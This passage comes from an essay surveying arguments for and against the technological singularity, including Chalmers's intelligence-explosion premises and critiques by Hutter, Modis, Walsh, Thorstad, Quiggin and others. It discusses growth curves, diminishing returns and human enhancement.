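Academic philosophers mostly left the subject alone until David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, took it up. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out Good's reasoning as numbered premises, so that an opponent would have to say which one was false. He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse, which makes it the same thing as superintelligence. His premises are, in short:

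1. AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon.

It follows that AI++ will exist "before too long". He attaches the rider "absent defeaters" to every line.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, a system of parts that obey laws, so people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves. Such a simulation would be an AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster.

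Penrose and J. R. Lucas hold that no conventional computer can match human thought. Chalmers replies that an AI need not be a conventional computer. If the brain relies on some special quantum process, engineers could build a device that uses the same process. John Searle and Ned Block object that a machine could copy all our behaviour without understanding anything. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, because machines with apparently superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not they understood it. This measure is enough for a claim about capability, but it wouldn't tell a person who planned to become such a system whether they would still be conscious. The one objection Chalmers regards as unrefuted, though poorly supported, is that something nonphysical, which no one can build or simulate, helps to run the brain.

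The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. If they use a method they can easily improve, which Chalmers calls an extendible method, a better AI should soon follow. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, since getting better at reproducing does not give people more intelligent children. Brain simulation is not extendible either, because a perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original. Kurzweil's early plan to copy the brain's methods would therefore need a further step to exceed the human level, such as faster hardware or deliberate changes to the copy. Machine learning and artificial evolution look extendible, and Chalmers thinks one of them would work if AI is possible at all. An opponent could still argue that human intelligence is at a peak, or that human-level AI is the most we are able to build. Chalmers finds both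 unlikely, since it would be a coincidence if evolution had stopped just at the limit.

The explosion depends on the third premise. Suppose each generation of machines designs the next, and each is more intelligent than its designer by the same ratio. With a ratio of 1.1, a gain of 10 per cent per generation, intelligence passes a hundred times its starting value in the 49th generation. Now suppose the gain halves each generation, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5, and so on. Every machine still builds a better one, and the generations can continue forever, but intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting value.

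So the premise depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers this the most promising place to attack the argument. In its defence, he says that a modest difference in ability between Turing and an average person was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Turing's designs were very important, but none of them was as intelligent as Turing, so the comparison does not show that a cleverer designer produces a proportionately cleverer product. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, recast Good's argument as one about growth through reinvesting thought, and presented the economics of that growth as an open problem. The philosopher David Thorstad has since given diminishing returns as a main reason to doubt that any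 explosion will occur.

Chalmers also answers people who deny that intelligence is a single measurable thing. He maintains that the argument works for any ability that meets two conditions. People must be able to build a system that has more of the ability than they do, and an increase in it must bring a proportionate increase in the ability to build such systems. Programming might qualify. Other abilities would then grow only to the extent that they correlate with that one. Better programming might bring better science but do nothing for wisdom or happiness. The word "intelligence" can therefore mislead in discussions of superhuman cyborgs, because an explosion in one skill would not make an enhanced person better at everything.

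### What "absent defeaters" buys and what it costs

A defeater, in Chalmers's sense, is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. He mentions disasters, disinclination and active prevention. Examples could be a nuclear war, an AI+ that decides a successor is not in its interest, or a worldwide ban. Diminishing returns are not a defeater, because they would mean the capacity was never there. If a lack of capacity also counted, the conclusion would be trivial, because it would mean only that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it.

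Chalmers thinks motives are the most likely obstacle, though he doubts they would remain one forever. When he discussed the matter with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not block such research, because that would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. Vinge reasoned the same way in 1993, writing that laws against automation merely ensure that someone else gets it first.

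The time spans are loose, as is the rider. "Before long" means within centuries, "soon after" means within decades, and "before too long" means the two combined. Chalmers chose these spans to be more cautious than his own view, and thought "within years" would be a reasonable reading of the later steps.

This makes Chalmers's claim much safer than a dated prediction. Kurzweil's forecast fails if there is no merger by the end of 2045, whatever the cause, but Chalmers's conditional still stands if a war delays AI by a century. It also does not depend on hardware trends, which he considered a poor guide because he saw software as the main bottleneck.

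The same features make it less informative. A government that accepted all three premises would not know whether to prepare for 2040 or 2340, or whether to prepare at all, since the argument assigns no probability to the absence of defeaters. Someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance, given the ones before it, and thought defeaters as likely as not would put the chance of superintelligence at about one in four. Someone equally convinced of the premises who expected a lasting ban would put it near zero. Chalmers gave odds only for the first step, and separately from the argument. In 2010 he thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, but he would have been surprised if it came within three decades.

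After hearing Chalmers present the argument, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained on the website of the IEET, a think tank for emerging technologies, that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper defines them, but only by comparison with humans and mice, and leaves open how to measure the distance. Prinz (2013) thinks the most serious problem is that human life may end long before any singularity. Chalmers counts such a disaster as a defeater, and his conclusion is conditional on there being no defeaters, so Prinz's objection does not refute it. But the objection matters a great deal to a reader who wants to know what will happen.

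The boundary of the term "defeater" is a harder problem. Chalmers concedes that it can be unclear whether a circumstance stops a capacity from being used or shows that the capacity never existed, and he gives resource limits as an example. Suppose an AI+ designs three better successors and progress then stops because nobody can build enough chip factories. A supporter of the argument can call the shortage a defeater, and a critic can say that the third premise was false.

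Events could still refute the third premise. If an AI+ had plenty of resources, wanted to improve on itself, and failed after many decades of trying, the premise would be false on any fair reading. But that test would be possible only after people had built a machine more intelligent than any human.

### The same loop with people in it

Good's four steps do not require a machine. An engineer with superior abilities could design a better enhancement, install it, and use the added ability to design the next one. Chalmers allows for this by setting the human baseline at today's level of intelligence and counting a brain with computing implants as artificial. A sufficiently intelligent cyborg therefore counts as an AI+ and can start an intelligence explosion.

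The British philosopher David Pearce describes a biological version of this feedback in *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012). If parents choose or edit their children's genes, each generation can design a cleverer one, but he expects the gains to accumulate over hundreds and perhaps thousands of years. He calls this a momentous discontinuity but not a "BioSingularity". He expects much faster change once adults can edit the genes in their own living bodies. "Biohackers" would then add, delete and customise their own genetic code, grow new neurons and even reshape the skull to make room for them, and each improvement would make them better at planning the next.

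Pearce's own example shows how tricky this would be. Joe Tsien and his colleagues gave mice extra copies of the gene for a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better, but they were also more sensitive to pain. A person who copied the experiment might then alter another gene to dull the pain, and would have to find out what that did. Pearce expects software to help with the growing number of combinations of genetic changes.

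The human loop and the software loop differ mainly in how long one turn takes. A computer can edit a program, test it and copy the improved version to any number of machines. Pearce writes that a controlled trial of genetic enhancement in humans would take decades and would be hard to interpret because nearly everyone is genetically unique. A genetically edited child has to grow up and train before designing anything. The table shows how long the 49 turns mentioned earlier, at a gain of 10 per cent each, would take at plausible cycle times.

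| Who improves | One turn of the loop | Assumed length | Time for a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Edit, test, copy | One month | About 4 years |
| Adults with implants or edited genes | Design, trial, treatment | 20 years | About 980 years |
| Children with edited genes | Design, birth, upbringing, training | 25 years | About 1,225 years |

The lengths are illustrative, and a larger gain per turn would shorten every row. If each turn doubled intelligence, a hundredfold gain would take seven turns, or seven months for software and 140 years for the adults. The ratio between the two times would stay the same. The germline row is consistent with Pearce's timescale of hundreds to thousands of years.

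Adults could shorten their turn in two ways. They could skip the trials, as Pearce expects many biohackers to do, though he admits this would probably lead to accidents and personal tragedies. Or they could test a change in simulation before making it in a body, which he expects computers to do on a large scale. Most of the cycle would then run in software, and its speed would come more from the machines than from the improved people. This does not trouble Pearce, because he expects humans and AI to improve each other, and the human line to end in symbiosis and then metamorphosis. He would still keep an organic core, partly because he thinks digital computers have no experiences.

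For implants, Kurzweil's order of events, in which superhuman AI comes before the brain connection, fits this arithmetic better than a feedback loop among engineers. Feedback could then explosively improve the AI that designs the implants, while the people who receive them must still wait for surgery, for regulatory approval and for their brains to adapt. Chalmers expects human enhancement to be limited even without those delays, because biological tissue is slow and the brain's architecture may cap what it can do. He therefore thinks enhancement that keeps a biological core is likely to be at best a first stage.

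He does see an advantage in starting from people, because enhanced humans would probably keep roughly human values, whose faults we at least understand. Vinge, by contrast, worries that they would inherit our competitiveness. Both may be right, since a being can have familiar values and still be dangerous once it is much stronger than its neighbours.

### Speed or intelligence

Faster hardware could also create feedback. If computer speed doubles with every two years of design work, and AIs as fast as people take over the design, the first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. These times add up to four years, by which point speed would be infinite if physics allowed it. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, made this argument in 1985, and Yudkowsky wrote the short version that others repeat. Chalmers calls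 it a speed explosion and points out that it could happen without an intelligence explosion, and that an intelligence explosion could happen without it.

The AI researcher Marcus Hutter agreed with most of Chalmers's analysis but thought it left out what it would mean for intelligence to explode. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines a virtual world whose inhabitants are simulated people, or other intelligent programs, running on ever faster computers. If the computers speed up the inhabitants and their surroundings equally, nobody inside notices a change, and for them inventions arrive at the usual pace. If they could look out at the real world, they would see it slow down and finally stop.

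For a while, people outside could record events in the virtual world and replay them in slow motion, falling further and further behind. Later their recorders would fail to keep up. What they did capture might look like noise, because an efficient society compresses its messages, and perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random data. Hutter therefore asks in what sense an explosion has happened, since the insiders do not feel it and the outsiders cannot recognise it as an increase in intelligence.

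The result changes if only the thinker speeds up. Such a mind has more time to reflect on each observation, so its decisions should improve, but it receives less information per hour of its own time. Faster thinking shortens only the thinking part of the loop. If an engineer thought a thousand times faster, a one-year trial of her next implant would still take a year, which would feel to her like a thousand years.

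Intelligence may also have a ceiling. In a world that contained only noughts and crosses, no player, however clever or fast, could beat one who plays perfectly. Chess has a perfect strategy too, although no computer can run it in practice. Hutter imagines scoring chess programs from 0 to 1, with 1 for perfect play, and supposes that programs approach 1 within a fixed time. On that scale there is no explosion. But if we report 1/(1 − I) instead, where I is the original score, the same programs' scores grow without limit, with 0.9 becoming 10, 0.99 becoming 100 and 0.999 becoming 1,000. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible for chess, but thinks the real world may be rich enough to have no ceiling.

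Hutter and Shane Legg have defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. In theory, a perfect agent, which Hutter calls AIXI, has the highest possible score, but no computer can run it. He doubts that humans are already close to the top, though he cannot rule it out. Even with this upper limit, he adds, a tiny advantage might decide which agent wins, as a split second can decide a race.

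Other definitions distinguish speed from intelligence differently. Muehlhauser (2012) adopts Yudkowsky's description of intelligence as the power to steer the world towards one's goals, divided by the resources used. By that standard, a program that reaches the same results with a tenth of the computing is more intelligent, whereas Hutter is inclined to call it merely faster. The choice of definition matters for Good's loop because much of engineers' work on software reduces the computing it needs.

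Hutter thinks this century may see a technological explosion that deserves the name singularity. He is certain it would include an explosion in speed, but considers an explosion in intelligence only possible. He also finds an intelligence explosion implausible in a world with a fixed amount of computing, even if its inhabitants keep improving their algorithms. If he is right, Good's loop needs a growing supply of hardware as well as cleverness, so it still depends on factories, energy and money.

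A speed explosion alone could be serious for the people outside. Vinge's prisoner has no deeper insight than his jailers but escapes by thinking faster. Hutter adds that if the virtual world grows by turning more and more matter into computers, outsiders will have to compete with it for resources and will probably lose.

Hutter also applies the analysis to people with brain-computer interfaces. A human brain has a bounded capacity, so its intelligence cannot explode, however fast the connection. The intelligence of an augmented brain might, but the growth would take place in the artificial part, until the biological part became superfluous. Hutter describes this as a gradual way of being drawn into the world inside the computers. An engineer who joined the feedback loop this way would start as its designer, but her own neurons would do a smaller share of the work with each cycle.

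## The case that it is a poor forecast: growth that levels off

Kurzweil's trends and Good's feedback loop both need growth to continue long after people first notice it. Some critics treat the singularity as an empirical claim, compare it with measured growth, and conclude that growth will slow too early for a singularity to occur. A few of their arguments, if correct, would rule out any singularity, while others count only against a date in the 2040s or one way of getting there.

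### Exponentials that turn into S-curves

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant, reviewed Kurzweil's 2005 book for the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, starts from a law that biologists use for rabbits in a fenced field. The rate of growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come, so it is slow at either end and fastest halfway. The solution is the logistic curve:

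X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and a is the steepness. Long before the midpoint the formula reduces to an exponential.

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every two years. The table compares it with an S-curve that grows almost identically at first but has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve | Exponential is higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
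| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.1% |
| 8 | 16 | 15.7 | 1.6% |
| 12 | 64 | 60 | 6.4% |
| 14 | 128 | 113 | 13% |
| 16 | 256 | 204 | 26% |
| 20 | 1,024 | 506 | 102% |
| 30 | 32,768 | 970 | 34 times |

In year 12, an analyst whose measurements could be off by ten per cent cannot tell the S-curve from the exponential. Modis thinks most people would accept a 15 per cent gap as clear, which occurs when the S-curve has reached about 13 per cent of its ceiling. A trend that has just begun to fall visibly short of an exponential therefore has only about a sevenfold increase left.

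He applies this to what Kurzweil calls the "knee" of the curve, where an exponential seems to shoot upwards. An exponential has no knee, because the bend moves whenever someone rescales the graph. Modis redefines it as the moment when growth begins to affect society very seriously. In his examples of US oil production, transistors on a chip and world population, that moment came when the quantity was between 7 and 13 per cent of its ceiling. If computing is now at its knee, it can grow at most about fourteenfold.

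The weak point in Modis's argument is how he finds the ceiling. An S-curve with a ceiling of a million would fit the first twelve years in the table just as well, so the early data cannot determine where growth will stop. Modis has to assume that things begin to matter to society at a roughly fixed fraction of their final size, and he supports this with a few cases and a comparison with tree seedlings. His population forecasts also depend heavily on the choice of data. Data from 1900 to 2009 give an S-curve that fits on a chart ending at ten billion people, while data from the time of Christ onwards give one that levels off at 1.75 trillion in the year 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75 per cent. Some of his ceilings have also failed, including his cap on internet use at 72 per cent of Americans.

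Modis has a stronger case where growth has already slowed. Kurzweil presented US economic output as exponential because it correlated highly with an exponential. Modis replies that two straight lines also correlate perfectly with each other, even if one is almost vertical and the other almost flat. Chi-squared, which measures the mismatch between a curve and the data, was about three times as high for the exponential as for an S-curve (3,250 against 1,112). This is evidence about the economy, though, and computing could still grow quickly while the economy slowed.

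According to Modis, Kurzweil answers that exponential trends will turn into S-curves, but only after the singularity, when it no longer matters for the forecast. Until then, he expects new S-curves to replace old ones. Modis objects that such a succession also levels off. Over three centuries, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves that together form one large S-curve. Italian railways spread in three waves that also combine into one.

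In Modis's model, the waves grow longer and larger up to the middle of the large curve, then shorter and smaller. If product generations have shrunk to a third of their greatest length, the technology is about 87 per cent exhausted. Kurzweil instead takes ever shorter generations as a sign of acceleration. Near a ceiling, each new generation should add less than the last, while on Kurzweil's account each should keep multiplying performance.

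Modis and Kurzweil both accept that computing has a limit, but they disagree about how high it is. Kurzweil puts ultimate computing power at 10⁵⁰ calculations per second and beyond. Modis expects such figures to prove at least 25 orders of magnitude too high, mostly because nobody will want that much computing power, just as people stopped asking for thinner pocket calculators. But even 10²⁵ calculations per second would equal the computing power of a billion human brains, by Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ per brain.

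The S-curve argument rules out endless growth, which Kurzweil does not predict. It weakens his 2045 forecast only if the ceiling is low, and fitting a curve to early data cannot establish that. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) describe the wider debate about AI as more a philosophical disagreement over the history and future of technological change than a technical one. That description fits here, since Modis and Kurzweil look at the same curves and disagree about how much growth lies beyond them.

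### Milestones that produce their own acceleration

For the ages before computers, Kurzweil measures progress by the time between major steps. One of the central charts in his 2005 book uses a dataset that Modis had collected for his own articles. Modis took 302 milestones from fifteen timelines and grouped them into 28 clusters, from the Big Bang to the internet.

Modis has been frank about the faults in his data. Only twelve of the timelines were independent. One came without dates, so he supplied them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. One source was an assignment that a biology professor posted online for his class. Only one timeline, Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", covered the whole period with dates.

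Modis also assumes that all 28 milestones are about equally important, defining importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. The change a milestone brings is then one divided by the gap that follows it. The milestone that includes writing and the wheel comes 2,470 years before the next one, and the milestone that includes DNA and the transistor comes 45 years before the internet. By this method, the second brought 55 times as much change as the first. That figure comes entirely from the dates and the assumption of equal importance, not from any measurement of change.

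Modis also suspects that people remember recent events better. A woman told him that he should have included Facebook, which she considered as important as the internet, and he wondered whether anyone would know what either was in a thousand years. Fading memory alone would make the milestones cluster near the present, whenever the list was made.

Modis fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to the data. On the exponential, the next milestones were due in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. By 2022 they would arrive every six days, and change would become infinite within a year after that. On the S-curve, the next milestones come in 2033, 2078 and 2146. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis says that none of the three milestones the exponential required by then had appeared.

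Modis's verdict depends on what he accepts as a milestone, and he has good reason to be strict. Still, a curve that leads to infinite change in the early 2020s is plainly wrong. In the short run, his preferred curve is closer to Kurzweil's forecast than it may seem. Modis thinks the milestone it predicts for 2033 could be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, which would put it only four years after Kurzweil's date for human-level AI. They disagree about what follows, because Modis expects the next milestone to take another 45 years.

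These criticisms undermine only the use of cosmic history to support the forecast. That history is the source of much of Kurzweil's confidence that the next computing technology will arrive on time. The criticisms do not affect the price curve for computers, which uses a well-defined unit, or the argument from feedback, which doesn't depend on history.

### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn’t Near* in *MIT Technology Review*. They supposed that a singularity "might one day occur" but thought it was a very long way off, and so disputed Kurzweil's date.

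AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out the argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, people must understand the brain in scientific detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought that reaching this detailed understanding by 2045 would require science to accelerate massively, and they expected it to slow down instead. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and increasingly complicated theories, an effect Allen and Greaves called the complexity brake. In a passage that The Dish quoted in *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they observed that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find between neurons.

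In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen seemed not to have read the 2005 book whose title he was parodying, since Allen's article cited only the 2001 essay and did not address the book's arguments. He also repeated his argument that the genome is too small to hold an endlessly complicated design. He now put the compressed genome at about 50 million bytes, roughly half of it relating to the brain, and pointed out that much of the brain repeats the same patterns.

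The genome limits how complicated the brain's initial design can be, but scientists may still find it hard to work out that design from the finished organ. Even a short computer program can produce output that is very hard to trace back to the program. Kurzweil's answer therefore weakens the claim that the brain is too complex to understand, but it is less relevant to how long understanding it will take.

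The transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, tried to avoid the problem by pointing out that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. A simulation built from a good enough brain scan might therefore run without a theory of the brain. This route, the second of Allen and Greaves's, would require knowing which details a scan must capture, and, as Chalmers noted, a faithful copy is no more intelligent than the original until somebody finds a way to improve it.

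Since 2011 AI has advanced mainly through large neural networks, which engineers train on data without first explaining how the brain works. Kurzweil now relies on their success for his 2029 date. The complexity brake is therefore a much weaker argument against superhuman machines than it was, though it remains a stronger one against the cyborg. Adding artificial neurons to a living cortex requires knowing what the neighbouring cells are doing and how they will respond, and the variation that Allen and Greaves described makes this harder. Kurzweil can reply that superhuman AI will do that research, in which case the date of the merger depends on how much the brake slows an AI too.

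### Walsh's six arguments

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expects superhuman machines but doubts that runaway growth in intelligence will follow. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) puts their arrival 30 or 40 years away, so its earliest date is one year after Kurzweil's 2045. Walsh defines the singularity as the point at which a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence begins to grow exponentially.

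Walsh starts with two mathematical quibbles. The first is that exponential growth never becomes infinite at a definite date, so it is not a singularity in the mathematical sense. Kurzweil, who does not expect infinite growth, had already answered this in his 2006 *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* by pointing to the event horizon in the black hole comparison. The second quibble is more troublesome, because exponential growth on one scale of intelligence is steady growth on a logarithmic scale, and nobody has shown which scale is right.

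The six arguments follow, and they have different targets.

Walsh, adapting Vinge, says that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. People also need years of experience and training, and it is not clear that a higher clock speed can replace that experience and training. This is an argument against inferring intelligence from computing power alone, but not against forecasts that include better software, as Kurzweil's does.

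Walsh also sees nothing special about the human level. Human intelligence covers a range, and writers who expect an explosion once machines pass it rarely say whether they mean the average person or the cleverest who ever lived. If they reply that people are special because only people can design new minds, he objects that this assumes we are clever enough to design one that can start an explosion. He is right that a machine slightly better than us might not be enough. But the human level still matters in one way, because the first designers will be human and Good's loop starts when a machine outdoes its designers. Walsh allows that there may be a tipping point at some higher level, so his argument bears on when an explosion might start.

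He considers one of the strongest arguments to be that being good at a task is different from being able to improve at it. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had transformed speech recognition and computer vision by 2016, but the improvements to deep learning itself came from human researchers, not from systems recognising speech. People also find it much easier to learn a task than to learn how to learn, and IQ scores, without testers' readjustments, have risen only slowly over a century. If this distinction held for every possible system, it would prevent an intelligence explosion in any century. The argument is weaker as a generalisation from the systems of 2016, because a program that writes software or designs experiments uses the same skills that AI research requires.

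Diminishing returns can limit how far machines improve, much as shrinking gains threaten Chalmers's third premise. In Walsh's example, each generation's improvement is half the previous one, and the total stays below twice the starting level. Walsh adds that problems may also become harder faster than machines become better, and quotes Allen and Greaves on the complexity brake. This is a reason to doubt any intelligence explosion, but not to doubt that machines could improve for other reasons, such as larger budgets.

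Intelligence may also have limits. Some are physical, like the speed of light. Others might emerge from complexity. One example is Dunbar's number, a limit of 100 to 250 stable relationships that a person can maintain, which the anthropologist Robin Dunbar inferred from primate brain sizes. Walsh sees no reason to think that human intelligence is near such a limit, and little reason to think that the limit is far above us. Without an estimate of where the limit lies, this argument is not evidence against a particular date or even against a very large gain in intelligence.

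Walsh's last argument is that some problems need an amount of computation that grows too fast for any computer to keep up. Take a program that tries every possible order of the items on a list. With 20 items there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and a computer a million times faster could handle only 24 items in the same time. Other problems are undecidable, so no program can solve every case of them. Walsh concedes that such results mostly describe the worst case, and that AI usually looks for good answers by short cuts, although short cuts have limits too. But people face the same obstacles, and a machine could be far ahead of every human without being able to solve these problems. The argument therefore suggests limits on what superintelligence could do, but doesn't show that it can't exist.

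Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, answered Walsh's six arguments in his paper *The Singularity May Be Near* (2018), which Logan and Braga (2020) reprinted in *AI and the Singularity*. He thought a singularity more likely than Walsh did, but their positions were close from the start because Walsh had only called it improbable.

### Thorstad and the burden of proof

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses diminishing returns as part of a larger case against the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that the claim depends on growth assumptions its defenders have not adequately supported, and that a claim so far outside ordinary experience needs unusually good evidence.

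He gives four further reasons for doubt. First, good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and several fields have needed ever more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. Second, a process with many necessary parts can go no faster than the part that is hardest to improve, so an AI that designed chips instantly would still have to wait for a factory. Third, chips face physical constraints as transistors approach the size of a few atoms, and the plants that make them are becoming more expensive. Fourth, extra computing power has brought smaller and smaller gains. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and the prediction of protein shapes, steady improvement has required exponentially more of it.

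Thorstad then argues that the best-known defences do not overcome these doubts. One is Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person. Another is from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes the rate of improvement as optimisation power (the effort and skill applied) divided by recalcitrance (the system's resistance to improvement). Bostrom thinks recalcitrance may be low when machines reach the human level, for example because there is already more hardware in place than the first programs can use well. But a machine can use up spare hardware only once, and growth over many generations needs recalcitrance to stay low after that.

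Defenders of the forecast can fairly reply that ideas getting harder to find would not by itself stop an explosion. Suppose a machine takes 12 months to make its successor twice as capable, and a machine twice as capable works twice as fast. If each further doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the doublings take 12 months, then 9, then 6.75, and infinitely many fit within four years. If each needs three times as much work, they take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress keeps slowing. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in this simple model progress speeds up only if the work per doubling grows by less than a factor of two.

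People have begun to measure this. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a November 2026 Noahpinion post by the economics writer Noah Smith, reviews the dispute. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last, and they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. But METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the recent acceleration at the AI company Anthropic. Smith warns that this estimate relies on the company's unpublished data and a good deal of guesswork.

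Thorstad's argument is best read as a challenge to anyone who treats an intelligence explosion as the default. It applies whatever date is predicted for the explosion, but it does not prove that one is impossible, and the bottlenecks he describes could still allow a slower rise to superintelligence. The argument is strongest against feedback among enhanced people, who would face the same shortage of new ideas and would also have to wait for operations and trials.

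### Chaisson's acceleration without a break

Eric Chaisson accepts the claims of acceleration and superintelligence and objects only to the turning point. He measures change throughout cosmic history by energy rate density, the energy flowing through a system per second per unit of mass. Eden calls this a powerful counterargument, because one physical quantity applies to galaxies, living things and aeroplanes.

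The Sun gives off about 0.0002 watts per kilogram, a person at rest uses about 1.4, and a human brain uses about 14. On this scale, the evolution of brains was one step among several, and superintelligence would be another.

Chaisson's measure, power used per kilogram, does not reliably track intelligence, however. A cruising airliner uses a few hundred watts per kilogram, far more than a brain, but is not more intelligent. An event can also be routine on a cosmic scale and still end human affairs as we know them, which is all that the definition of a singularity requires. The arrival of humans was one more step on Chaisson's scale, but it was a sharp break for many other species. His argument counts against a singularity of cosmic significance, but it has no bearing on Kurzweil's date or on the merger of people with machines.

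### Quiggin's knife-edge

The Australian economist John Quiggin reviewed Kurzweil's book in 2005 on the group blog Crooked Timber. In October 2026 he reposted the review as *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), with a new subtitle comparing superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always said to be twenty years away. The joke is partly fair to AI forecasts in general, but it doesn't fit Kurzweil, whose date for the singularity was forty years away in 2005 and is nineteen years away now.

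Quiggin's early doubts concerned the biological half of the forecast. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), he wrote that Kurzweil lost him by claiming that taking large numbers of pills and supplements every day had kept Kurzweil's biological age at 40 for fifteen years. Quiggin noted that the jacket photograph showed a man in his early fifties. This weakens confidence in Kurzweil's judgement about biotechnology and so, indirectly, in his forecast of cyborgs, but it has no bearing on AI.

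His economic argument depends on how much more computing people buy when it gets cheaper, which economists call the elasticity of demand. If the price halves and people buy exactly twice as much, the elasticity is one and spending stays the same. If they buy 2.1 times as much, spending rises by 5 per cent with each halving, and after thirty halvings it is more than four times as high. If they buy only 1.9 times as much, spending falls to about a fifth of its original level over the same period. Small differences in demand therefore determine whether computing takes over the economy or shrinks within it, which explains the image of a knife-edge.

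For decades, Quiggin says, the elasticity has stayed so close to one that information technology has kept a broadly constant share of the economy. When he reposted the review in November as *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), he applied the question to the firms now building data centres. If superintelligent agents arrive, AI will grow until it takes over the economy. Otherwise it will transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, but leave others much as they were, and most of the money invested in the data centres will be lost. He found the second outcome "a bit more plausible" at the time, but said nobody could tell for sure.

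The argument applies directly to Kurzweil's model, in which growing spending on computing speeds up improvement. If that spending levels off, the second of his two loops weakens and his predicted dates move later. The argument doesn't rule out a singularity that comes later or from cheaper methods, and Quiggin accepts that superintelligent agents would overturn the old pattern of demand. It is also compatible with machines surpassing every human at mathematics while most of the economy goes on as before.

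## The case that it is not a forecast at all: faith, myth and metaphysics

Modis, Walsh and Thorstad treat the singularity as a doubtful forecast, so they examine the data, question the growth assumptions and suggest different curves. Other critics think it is not a forecast at all. In their view, people believe in the singularity much as others believe in the Last Judgement, and better data would change little. Some of these critics are philosophers who ask what could justify the belief, and others are scholars of religion who recognise its story from religious traditions.

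### Weighty, unseen and temporally removed

Selmer Bringsjord, an AI researcher and logician at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, makes the charge most precisely in a chapter written with Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello for Eden, Moor and colleagues' *Singularity Hypotheses*. They start from a class of events they call "wutr", for weighty, unseen and temporally removed. An event is weighty if knowing it was coming would make rational people significantly change their beliefs and behaviour. It is unseen if it involves beings nobody can yet see, and temporally removed if it lies beyond the recent past or the immediate future.

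Their main examples are the miracles of the Christian creeds, such as the virgin birth and the Resurrection. They argue that the singularity has the same structure as a miracle claim, though they do not call it supernatural, and that the questions philosophers have long asked about belief in miracles therefore apply to it too.

They grade the answers on a nine-step scale borrowed from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, which runs from certainly false to certain. The middle step is "counterbalanced", for propositions on which a rational person would not bet either way. The steps above it are probable, beyond reasonable doubt, evident and certain. A truth of logic is certain, but it is only evident that there is a coffee cup in front of you, because you could be hallucinating.

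Bringsjord and his co-authors then distinguish three attitudes toward belief in a wutr event. Rationalists require a formally valid deduction from premises that are at least probable, and stricter ones require premises that are evident or certain. Empiricists require normal sense perception of the being or event itself, perhaps extended by deduction. Fideists hold that one ought to believe even though every available argument has at least one premise that is counterbalanced or worse.

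They test Good's argument in Chalmers's three-step form and concentrate on the first step, that people will build human-level AI. They examine the grades one at a time.

Bringsjord and his co-authors argue that the premise that AI will reach the human level is not certain. They suppose that human minds process information in ways no ordinary computer can. One model of this is the infinite-time Turing machine, an idealised computer that can finish infinitely many steps and then carry on. They also suppose that AI runs on ordinary computers and that ordinary computation could carry out the process of building it. These suppositions are consistent, and if all of them hold, AI never reaches the human level. Bringsjord and his co-authors think the same reasoning leaves the premise open to reasonable doubt, since one may reasonably suspect that minds can do more than ordinary computers.

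They also argue that the premise is not evident, because nobody perceives anything that supports it. Writing in 2012, they pointed out that a sharp toddler outdid every machine at conversation, and that no program could write code to compute a function from its mathematical definition, even a function from a beginners' programming class.

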